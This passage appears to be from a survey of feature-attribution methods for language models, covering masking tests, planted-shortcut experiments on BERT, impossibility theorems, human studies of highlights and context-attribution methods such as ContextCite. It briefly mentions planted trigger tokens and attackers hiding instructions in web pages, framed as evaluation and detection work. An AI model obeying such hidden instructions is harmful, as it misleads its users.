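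The next table shows the results for short film-review sentences. Each number is the area, in percent, between the accuracy curves for random masking and for masking by importance. A higher number is better, and a negative number means a result worse than random masking.

| Method | Keeping the sign | Ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | has no sign | 12.2 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
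| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | not applicable |

Beam search searches directly for the masking order that lowers performance fastest. Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are the most faithful. The second column suggests that much of their lead comes from using signed scores. A signed method can mask the words that support the correct label and leave those that oppose it, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Among unsigned scores, leave-one-out is only slightly ahead of the gradient norm. Integrated gradients might also have done better in this study with mask tokens as the baseline instead of zero vectors, since Enguehard found that the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

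A developer must plan for the procedure before fine-tuning, so it can't be used to check a model that is already in service. The check in step 2 can show that masked texts are abnormal for the model but can't prove that they are normal. Madsen and colleagues also didn't measure how faithful the same methods are without masked fine-tuning, because they consider the test invalid for ordinary models. Making masks familiar to the model also doesn't resolve the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The two tests favour different highlights even for the toy model, which handles every combination of masks exactly as its formula specifies.

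### Searching for a high score

If a highlight is faithful when it passes a masking test, the obvious method is to search for the highlight that scores best on the test. Hase and colleagues compared several search methods with LIME and integrated gradients, generally allowing each about 1,000 passes through the model. Even random search, which tries random highlights and keeps the best, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. For pairs of sentences, the sufficiency scores on ordinary BERT models, where lower is better, were −1.5 points for random search, 20.0 for LIME and 43.8 for integrated gradients. The only method that consistently beat random search was another search method, which improves several random highlights step by step.

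This comparison is somewhat circular, because a search chooses a highlight using the same test that is later used to evaluate it. Edin and colleagues mention a related criticism, that masking tests are themselves attribution methods and may measure how similar another method is to them. Optimising for such a test can also produce results that are meaningless to people. Feng and colleagues arrived at the reduced question "did" by looking for the shortest input that preserved the answer. A search is more defensible on a model trained with masks, and both Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues recommend using it that way.

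### Planting an answer in the data

Researchers can avoid relying on a masking test by teaching a model a rule and checking whether a highlight reveals it. Bastings and colleagues did this with special tokens that didn't occur in the original texts. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one token always indicates the positive class and another the negative class.
- **Token in context:** these tokens indicate the class only if a third token is also present.
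- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and whichever comes first indicates the class.

They inserted the tokens at random positions in copies of real texts and set the labels according to the rule. The copies made the datasets 20% larger. For the two rules that need a pair of tokens, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one token alone did not indicate the label.

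They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On new texts containing a shortcut, BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7%, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, no better than chance. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the predictions. The next table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked among the top one or two for BERT, depending on the rule.

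| Method | Short reviews: single token | Short reviews: token in context | Short reviews: ordered pair | Long reviews: token in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The gradient norm, the simplest method, was nearly perfect, but small changes in how the methods were computed affected the results. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its length reduced the first result from 0.99 to about 0.4. Integrated gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.29 when zero vectors replaced mask tokens as the baseline.

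The ranking also changed with the type of model. For a recurrent network, gradient times input found the single token every time, while the gradient norm found only about half of the planted tokens in the two-token rules. Gradient times input did less well on harder rules, dropping from 1.00 to 0.35 on long reviews when the token needed a context.

LIME usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token rather than the mask token, which supports the concern about unfamiliar inputs. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token.

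These results are the most relevant available to a developer who suspects that BERT has learned a shortcut such as "3 out of 10". But each comes from a single training run, and a planted rule that fully determines the label is unusually easy to find. A method might find it and still miss the weaker, scattered evidence behind most predictions. The planted tokens also always support the predicted class, so the gradient norm's lack of a sign doesn't lower its score. Madsen and colleagues add that such results describe models trained on altered data and may not apply to the model someone wants to explain.

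### When methods and tests disagree

Few practitioners run tests like these, but many notice that their tools give different results. Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their day-to-day work. The median correlation below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey cite also comes from this study.

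Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the toy model, leave-one-out gives 1, 0 and 0, while Shapley values give 1, 1 and 1, and both are correct answers to different questions. Methods that agree may still be unfaithful to the model, because they can share the same error.

Tests disagree as well, even when the model and the data stay the same. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on film reviews, using one classifier and four measures of faithfulness. Two of the measures were softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which weaken tokens instead of removing them. The plain gradient came first on both, with a soft comprehensiveness of 0.25, compared with 0.18 for the runner-up. The third measure tracks the model's performance as the top-ranked tokens are removed. On this measure the plain gradient came last, and first place went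 to DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity for a baseline input. LIME came first on the fourth. The paper names DeepLIFT as the most faithful method overall, "particularly on soft metrics", but its table shows DeepLIFT well behind the plain gradient on both soft measures.

Sun (2026) reports a similar problem with chain-of-thought reasoning. Training a model to do better on one faithfulness measure didn't consistently improve its results on others. This suggests that the measures capture different properties, so a method's average rank across them would be hard to interpret.

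Some patterns hold across several studies. Gradient times input is hard to recommend for BERT and related models because it did badly on planted shortcuts, was worse than random in its signed form on short film reviews, and came last by a wide margin in Enguehard's comparison. The gradient norm is good at finding words that matter a lot, but it can't show which class they support. Leave-one-out is a strong choice for a model that has learned to handle masks, particularly when the sign matters, but it can still miss redundant words. LIME was second to the gradient norm on planted shortcuts, and it beat integrated gradients in all ten sufficiency comparisons by Hase and colleagues. Results for integrated gradients depend heavily on the baseline.

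Relevance propagation did best in You and colleagues' comparison on BERT, but none of the planted-shortcut or masked fine-tuning experiments included it. Edin and colleagues tested DecompX, a related method that follows each token's contribution through all the layers. It was the best of eight methods for one BERT classifier on longer customer reviews, with a rescaled comprehensiveness of 0.75. For a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same film reviews, it reached only 0.44. Even a good method may therefore need to be tested again on each new model.

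### What a list of scores cannot show

Part of the problem is mathematical, so better software won't remove it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about methods that, like SHAP and integrated gradients, have two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. The second is a form of linearity, which means that if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

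Suppose a model adds up a separate number of points for each word, with 1 point for "her" and 0 for a mask. If the mask is the baseline, these two properties force the score for "her" to be 1, whether the model gives "his" 0, 1 or 5 points. This causes trouble because someone who sees only the score can't tell whether replacing "her" with "his" would lower the output, leave it unchanged or raise it.

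The theorem generalises this to models from any family rich enough to include such alternatives. For these models, conclusions about behaviour drawn from the scores alone aren't guaranteed to be better than random guesses. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to advising people how to change an unfavourable decision and to identifying features that a model shouldn't be using. They also show that even for very simple models, which don't meet the richness condition, these methods support wrong conclusions about changed inputs with significant probability.

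The theorem concerns guarantees, so the scores may still be informative about a particular trained model that behaves regularly. It doesn't cover methods that lack either completeness or linearity, such as leave-one-out, which isn't complete, although that doesn't make them reliable. Anyone who can run the model can also replace "her" with "his" and look at the output. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement unavoidable. That goes further than the theorem, which is about what complete and linear scores can reveal.

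*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution also fails on much simpler functions, with just one group of correlated features. The toy model shows how this can happen if we want to predict the effect of removing any set of words by adding up their scores. Removing either hospital word alone changes nothing, so each must score 0. But removing both lowers the output by 2, so their scores must also add up to 2, which is impossible. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features instead and proves a positive result for them. In the toy model, a score of 1 for "her" and 2 for the hospital words as a group would correctly predict the effect of removing either group or both, but not of removing a single hospital word.

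A more recent theorem concerns retrained models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features carry the same information. ("Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to completeness in integrated gradients.) The paper includes a computer-checked proof. Suppose "emergency" and "patient" always occur together in the training texts. One training run might produce a model that relies more on "emergency", and another an equally accurate model that relies more on "patient". A ranking that orders the two words has to change between the models to be faithful to both, so it isn't stable. It can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two words unranked. A company that regularly retrains its classifier should therefore expect highlights of interchangeable words to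 shift even if the predictions stay the same. The theorem doesn't limit explanations of a single fixed model.

### Tokens, pairs of tokens or pairs of phrases

Highlighting combinations of words might help if single scores can't express how words work together. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans (continuous phrases), with three attribution methods for each. It measures faithfulness, agreement with human annotators, complexity, and simulatability (how well the explanation helps to predict the model's output).

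Pairs of spans had a notable advantage on everything except faithfulness. Sun describes a trade-off for them between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations. The trade-off is plausible because a whole phrase looks more like an annotator's choice than a single word does, but also includes words such as "the" and "in", which may contribute little to the prediction. If the highlight is limited to a fixed number of tokens, these words leave less room for more influential ones.

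The comparison probably understates the value of pairs in one respect. To compare the three kinds fairly, Sun and colleagues flattened each set of pairs into a list of tokens and controlled for the number of tokens. Flattening discards the information about which parts belong together. In the toy model, "emergency" and "patient" would have a comprehensiveness of 2 whether the explanation presented them as a pair or as two separate tokens. To test the claim that they interact, a researcher would also have to remove each word alone and compare the results.

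## What do people learn from a highlight?

Even a faithful highlight is useful only if readers interpret its scores correctly and can use them. In experiments, people often struggle with both. Their interpretation of a shaded word depends partly on irrelevant features such as its length, and highlights have rarely made people better at predicting a model's behaviour or deciding when to follow it. Showing people text that lets them check an answer has worked better, but this text often comes from an ordinary search rather than an attribution method.

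### Do readers take in the scores as given?

Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from English online reviews, with the words highlighted in random shades of red. They presented the shading as an explanation of a sentiment classifier and asked the workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence was to the model. Because the shades were random, the researchers could compare how people read the same shade on different words.

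A word's shade had by far the largest effect on how important participants rated it, as it should. But ratings also rose with a word's length up to about eight letters and then fell, so "handsome" would tend to look more important than an equally shaded "but". Participants gave higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, and lower ratings to words in long sentences or next to many darker words. Their ratings also rose gradually during the experiment.

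A second study, with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and time. The statistical analysis uses its own continuous scale, so the effects are hard to express in rating points. On that scale, German words in capitals scored 1.91 higher than lower-case words, and words with a capital first letter scored 0.41 higher.

Some of these distortions may reflect doubt about the model rather than trouble reading colours. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they were unsure why it would matter. That is a reasonable reaction, but a developer checking whether a model relies on shortcuts needs to take such odd highlights seriously.

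Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in a third study, with 60 new participants and real integrated-gradients scores. In one, they used their statistical results to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened those words to compensate. This removed the upward drift over time, but word length then distorted the ratings in a different way. The other replaced the shading with a small bar chart, which gives every word the same drawing area, and this removed the effect of word length. Most of the other distortions remained under both remedies.

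How important a word looks also depends on how its neighbours are shaded, as Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. They collected ratings for 150 Wikipedia sentences, from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores. With random scores, a moderately shaded "York" tended to look more important if the "New" before it was darker, and less important if a neighbour outside the phrase was darker. With SHAP scores, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead, so the existence of neighbour effects is better established than their direction.

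Jacovi and colleagues question whether highlights should display scores word by word. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets users group words into phrases before it computes the scores. Participants in its user study said the tool improved their understanding of the language model, but people's opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to whether it helps them.

### Predicting what the model will do

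If a highlight helps someone understand a model, they should be able to predict its output correctly more often. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 trained undergraduates, some of whom took part twice. The 39 tests produced 2,166 responses about classifiers for film reviews and for tables of personal data. Each test compared one explanation method with no explanation, and the study covered five methods, including LIME.

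The tests came in two forms:

- **New inputs:** students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions.
- **Edited inputs:** students saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They then did the same with an explanation of the original prediction.

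The model was wrong on half of the inputs in the first form, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the correct label.

On film reviews, students correctly predicted the model's output about 63% of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval about −8.6 to +10.6). On tabular data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points, and the interval excluded zero. None of the other methods clearly helped on text when both forms of the test were combined.

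In one example, a highlight failed at this task. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the prediction to negative. LIME had included all three original words, but each had a weight below 0.04, while the formula's constant term was 0.91. These numbers gave no sign that the edits would reverse the prediction. As in the earlier example of "her" and "his", a word's score doesn't necessarily show the effect of replacing it.

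The interval is wide, so LIME might still help with text by a useful amount. The study also presented LIME's results as a list of five words with their weights, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from shading. Yin and Neubig's small experiment with GPT-2, described earlier, found gains of only a few points with highlights.

Students gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods on text, 4.8 out of 7, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

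### Making better decisions with a model

Many users care less about predicting what the model will do than about making the right decision with its help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, and about 100 completed each condition. The crowdworkers judged the sentiment of beer reviews and book reviews, and answered questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

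For the reviews, some participants worked alone and others saw the model's recommendation and confidence. Further groups also saw LIME highlights for either the recommended class or both classes. An "adaptive" display highlighted evidence for both classes only when the model's confidence was low. Another group saw adaptive highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the model was right 84% of the time. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw highlights for the recommended class, they were right 88% of the time, which isn't a significant difference. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence in any task. Even the hand-picked phrases didn't help, so better attribution scores alone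 might not have changed the result.

The overall figures combine opposite effects. On beer reviews, highlights for the recommended class improved decisions when the model was right and worsened them when it was wrong. They therefore increased over-reliance, which means accepting incorrect output. The LSAT results had the same pattern, but those explanations were written arguments, not highlights. On book reviews, however, people with highlights did 5% better on the model's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. The evidence that highlights increase over-reliance therefore comes from only one of the two review tasks, although a smaller pilot on beer reviews had results in the same direction.

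Marking evidence for both classes may reduce the problem. In the adaptive condition, participants agreed less often with low-confidence recommendations. Their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, because doubting a recommendation only helps if the person then finds the right answer.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Chen and others compared highlights with examples of similar cases on one tabular task and one text task. Only the examples improved overall performance. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* repeated these tasks with AI models in place of the human participants, but the models were already so accurate on the text task that explanations had little room to help. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises another concern, that models used in place of people can complete a task without using the explanations. Experiments with people therefore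 remain the better evidence.

Written explanations have done better in at least one recent experiment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answering LSAT questions got 72.5% right with a language model's explanations, compared with 48.5% when they saw only its predictions. The model alone got 60%, so participants weren't just copying it, but they corrected its wrong predictions less than half the time. Unlike a highlight, a written explanation can supply a missing step in the reasoning.

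### Checking an answer against a source

Someone checking a claim wants to know whether it is true, and text can help with that whether or not the model used it. It is therefore important to distinguish source passages shown as evidence from highlights computed from a model.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to assess eight claims each. For every claim, participants saw a language model's verdict and certainty and could open the two documents that the model had received. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

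Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between the groups. They said they had relied on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on any other source. Of those without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The explanations seem to have led participants to read less of the evidence, without measurably harming their decisions.

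None of the study's conditions included a highlight, though the written explanations did quote parts of the documents, so the study is relevant to highlights by analogy at most. It also can't show that the documents improved people's judgement, since every group had them. It does show that people will read evidence when it is easy to reach. In the online experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), where sources were links, participants clicked them only about 26% of the time.

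*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of support. The 162 participants, 54 per group, saw answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw three paragraphs that a search method had selected for sharing words with the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

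| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| Written explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If 30% of answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is

$$0.5 + \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{share accepted}}{0.6}$$

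Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people with written explanations were significantly worse at catching errors and just as confident as the others. The paragraphs saved time without making people worse at catching errors, although people who saw them rejected more correct answers.

The search method had no information about how the AI system produced its answers, so the paragraphs didn't explain the system. They helped because people could compare them with the answer. The explanations, however, came from a model that Irons and colleagues had instructed to justify every answer, even the wrong ones. A more balanced prompt might have produced less over-reliance.

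*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports similarly encouraging results for citations that link a chatbot's statements about data to the analysis behind them. In two crowdsourced experiments, people tended to rate correct statements as more accurate, and incorrect ones as less accurate, when the statements had citations. These ratings don't show how people would act on the statements.

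Highlights that a model writes itself have had a less welcome effect. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) prompted language models to mark key facts in a question and the matching facts in their answers. 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Some saw the coloured highlights, and others saw the same kind of text without them.

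| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With highlights, the students worked faster but accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice because models are usually right. By their figures, this holds when the model is wrong less than about 25% of the time. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, people would be right 81.5% of the time with highlights and 78.2% without. But someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be right 90% of the time, so this improvement is weak evidence that highlights help people check answers.

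### Why the results differ

Results are mixed partly because studies differ in how accurate the model is compared with the people using it. Bansal and colleagues point to an earlier study of fake hotel reviews in which people were right 51% of the time alone, 75% with help from a model that included highlights, and the model alone was right 87% of the time. When a model is that much better, anything that persuades people to follow it will raise their accuracy, even if they understand nothing about the model. When people and the model are equally accurate, persuading people to follow it can introduce as many errors as it corrects.

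The effect of highlights also depends on whether people would notice the model's mistakes without them. Most people working alone could correctly judge the book reviews that the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on the model less, which may explain why highlights did no harm in that task.

Another difference is whether the marked text is enough to judge the answer. If an AI system says that a study took place in Canada, a paragraph placing it in Scotland is enough to reject the answer. A highlighted compliment is weaker evidence that a review is positive, because the rest of the review may be negative. In arithmetic, highlights can show that the model copied the right numbers from the question, even when it then used them incorrectly. This might be why the students in the *HoT* experiment missed so many errors.

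Highlights can save more time on longer texts. Participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a beer or book review, so highlighting the important words could save them little time. Among those who mentioned using the highlights, 27% for beer and 32% for books said the highlights helped them read faster. But if the model highlights a positive opening, a reader who skims may miss a complaint at the end. With full articles, selected paragraphs saved about 13 seconds per judgement. These paragraphs may omit something when an answer draws on several parts of the article. For lists and summaries, people given the paragraphs were somewhat less accurate than people given the full text, though the difference was not significant.

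The studies compared here also differ in their participants, models and displays, so the comparisons suggest explanations but don't establish them. None of the experiments compared attribution highlights with retrieved passages on the same task. Doing so would help, as would adding a group that saw random highlights, because any rise in acceptance in that group would have to come from the display rather than the words it marked.

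So far, the evidence that highlights help people by directing them to text they can check comes mainly from source passages and citations. The results for beer reviews and model-written highlights support the view that highlights persuade people, but the book reviews are a counterexample. Almost all the participants were students or crowdworkers judging one case at a time. These experiments didn't test whether highlights help a developer who looks through hundreds of them for a shortcut such as "3 out of 10".

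## How are highlights made for models that write long answers?

A highlight for a long answer usually marks whole sentences of the prompt. Each sentence gets a score that estimates how much removing it would lower the probability of a chosen part of the answer. This method works fairly well when a model answers a question from a supplied document. It is less reliable when the document is long, when the model builds on text it wrote itself, or when outsiders can't see the model's probabilities.

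Highlights are easier to make for classifiers, which output a single label, than for models that write long answers. In a long answer, each token is a separate prediction that depends on the prompt and the tokens the model has already written.

### One target for a whole answer

To avoid explaining hundreds of predictions separately, researchers usually treat the answer, or part of it, as one string. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the target is the log probability of the whole string:

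$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

For each altered prompt, the software feeds the model the original answer and reads off the probability of each token, instead of having the model write a new answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, its log probability is $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$. If removing a sentence from the prompt lowers this to −4.6, the answer has become about ten times less likely.

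Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, added this target to Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods. In their main example, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, and the model has to continue "His personal interests include". The target is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." They estimated Shapley values for five details of the prompt by replacing them with alternatives, such as another name or city. The last column of the table shows the sum of the three scores in each row.

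| Detail | golf | hiking | cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

"Palm Coast" makes golf about three times as likely ($e^{1.08} \approx 2.9$) but makes hiking and cooking less likely, and these effects almost cancel over the three words. A highlight for the whole answer would leave "Palm Coast" nearly unshaded, even though the city strongly affected what the model wrote. The scores for "hiking" are also calculated after the model has already written "playing golf", so they don't measure whether the city makes the model less likely to mention hiking at all.

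Captum lets users choose which parts of the prompt get a score. Replacing only "Palm" would produce a city that doesn't exist, so it makes sense to treat "Palm Coast" as one unit, and perhaps to change the city and state together. A unit can also be an entire worked example. Miglani and colleagues scored four of these in a prompt that asked a model to classify an enthusiastic film review. All four lowered the log probability of "Positive", and the only positive example lowered it the most, by 0.28.

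### Removing random sets of sentences

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced the term "context attribution" for finding the parts of a supplied text that led a model to generate a particular statement. Their method, ContextCite, resembles LIME but works on sentences:

1. Remove a random set of sentences from the supplied text, so that each sentence has a 50% chance of staying.
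2. Record the probability $p$ that the model gives to the original statement, and convert it to $g = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts $g$ from which sentences are present, and use its coefficients as the scores.

If $v_{ki}$ is 1 when sentence $i$ is present in version $k$ and 0 otherwise, the fit minimises

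$$\sum_k \Big(g_k - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ki}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The last term penalises large coefficients and pushes most of them to exactly 0. Without it, 32 measurements couldn't determine the scores of the 98 sentences in one of the paper's examples, a text about Antarctica. The penalty is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In the Antarctica example it depended on two, and the effect of removing both was nearly equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

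Unlike LIME, ContextCite weights every altered version equally. This lets it detect a fact that appears twice, as with the hospital words in the toy model, but its formula may be inaccurate for the complete text.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that required several documents, and news summaries. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the log probability of the original answer fell. They also checked whether adding up the scores predicted the effects of random removals. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradient norms and a measure of similarity in meaning. Average attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

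ContextCite can also help find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page to make a model give a false answer. When such an attack succeeded, the method ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part of the text more than 95% of the time.

### Learning which attention weights matter

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs for every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduced this cost with a method called AT2, which predicts the effects of removal from attention weights. Each set of attention weights in a layer comes from a component called a head. AT2 learns one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$, and scores a source $i$ (a token or sentence) as

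$$a_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, A_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that the head pays to source $i$, averaged over the tokens of the statement.

An example about an American football game shows why it helps to treat heads separately. The model Phi-3.5-mini correctly states that a kicker scored from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to exactly these three numbers in the article, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging attention across all the heads gives the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token. AT2 gives its largest coefficient to a head that attends to relevant words, and its highlight resembles one made with 256 removals.

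Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, which took 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, computing a highlight takes less than half as long as a single run. If ContextCite uses 32 runs per answer, AT2 takes less computation in total after about 2,000 answers. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as task-specific ones, so they don't need to be learned again for each task.

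AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate formula for each answer with many removals, even on the model for which average attention failed. This answers part of the old objection to attention as an explanation, since attention weights can predict the effect of removing text if someone first uses removals to learn which heads are reliable. Because AT2 learns from removals, it shares any weakness of removal as a measure of influence. It also works only for models whose attention weights are available.

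### Citations that a model writes itself

Many chatbots add citations to their answers, but these citations differ from computed attributions. Developers train or prompt a model to write citations along with its statements, or use a second model to find suitable sources afterwards. They judge a citation by whether the source supports the statement. Context attribution instead looks for the text that caused the model to make the statement, whether or not that text supports it.

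| | Source influenced the statement | Source did not influence it |
|---|---|---|
| **Source supports the statement** | both should mark it | only a written citation should mark it |
| **Source does not support the statement** | only a computed attribution should mark it | neither should mark it |

A claim that a model makes because it misread a sentence belongs in the bottom left. No source supports the claim, so a good citation system would find nothing to cite, but a computed attribution could point to the misread sentence. A fact that the model recalled from training belongs in the top right if a document happens to confirm it.

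Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used ContextCite to find the sentences that influenced an answer, then asked the same model whether those sentences supported it. A lack of support was treated as a sign that the answer was wrong. On two sets of questions, this identified wrong answers considerably better than having the model check the answer against the entire text.

### Influence that passes through the answer

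Suppose a prompt contains three facts: a box holds 6 eggs, Ben buys 4 boxes, and he breaks 5 eggs. The model writes "Ben buys 24 eggs" and then "He has 19 left". To write the second sentence, it can take 24 from its own text and 5 from the prompt. A method that measures only the prompt's direct influence on "He has 19 left" may therefore highlight the broken eggs and miss the first two facts.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. It applies an existing attribution method to each generated sentence and scores both the prompt and the earlier generated sentences. It then sets negative scores to 0 and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If $A_{tj}$ is the resulting direct influence of sentence $j$ on generated sentence $t$, the total influence of prompt sentence $i$ is

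$$T_{ti} = A_{ti} + \sum_{j} A_{tj} T_{ji}$$

where the sum covers the generated sentences before $t$. Suppose "24 eggs" depends equally on the first two facts, and "19 left" depends 70% on "24 eggs" and 30% on the broken eggs. The first two facts then get $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$ each, and the third gets 0.30.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems and measured the fraction of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. For the method that replaces one sentence at a time, CAGE raised this fraction from 0.26 to 0.44 on Llama 3 8B and from 0.19 to 0.44 on Qwen 3 4B. It improved results for 17 of the 20 combinations of method and model, and the average improvement across all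 20 was 40%. In separate tests that removed the highest-scoring sentences first, CAGE improved every result reported for the arithmetic problems, by 16% on average.

The first measure favours CAGE somewhat, because it gives higher scores when credit is spread evenly, and CAGE tends to spread credit by passing influence through several sentences. Even so, the best result was only 0.64, so highlights still gave many relevant sentences too much or too little credit.

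CAGE also can't show that the prompt had little influence. Because the direct scores for each generated sentence add up to 1, the total for the prompt sentences is always 1. If the model recalled a fact from training, CAGE would still divide full credit among the prompt sentences, whereas ContextCite could give them all a score near 0. CAGE sets negative scores to 0, so its highlights can't show text that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz found that allowing negative scores made the results worse, because positive and negative influences cancelled or grew unstable as they passed along the graph.

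### Keeping the same amount of text

A comparison of methods can also mislead if the test keeps more text for some methods than for others. Huang and Chan (2026) found this flaw in softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which keep or hide each token at random with probabilities that depend on its score (*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*). For sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps most of the text.

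On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency, well above the 0.089 for integrated gradients. (Higher is better in this version of the test.)

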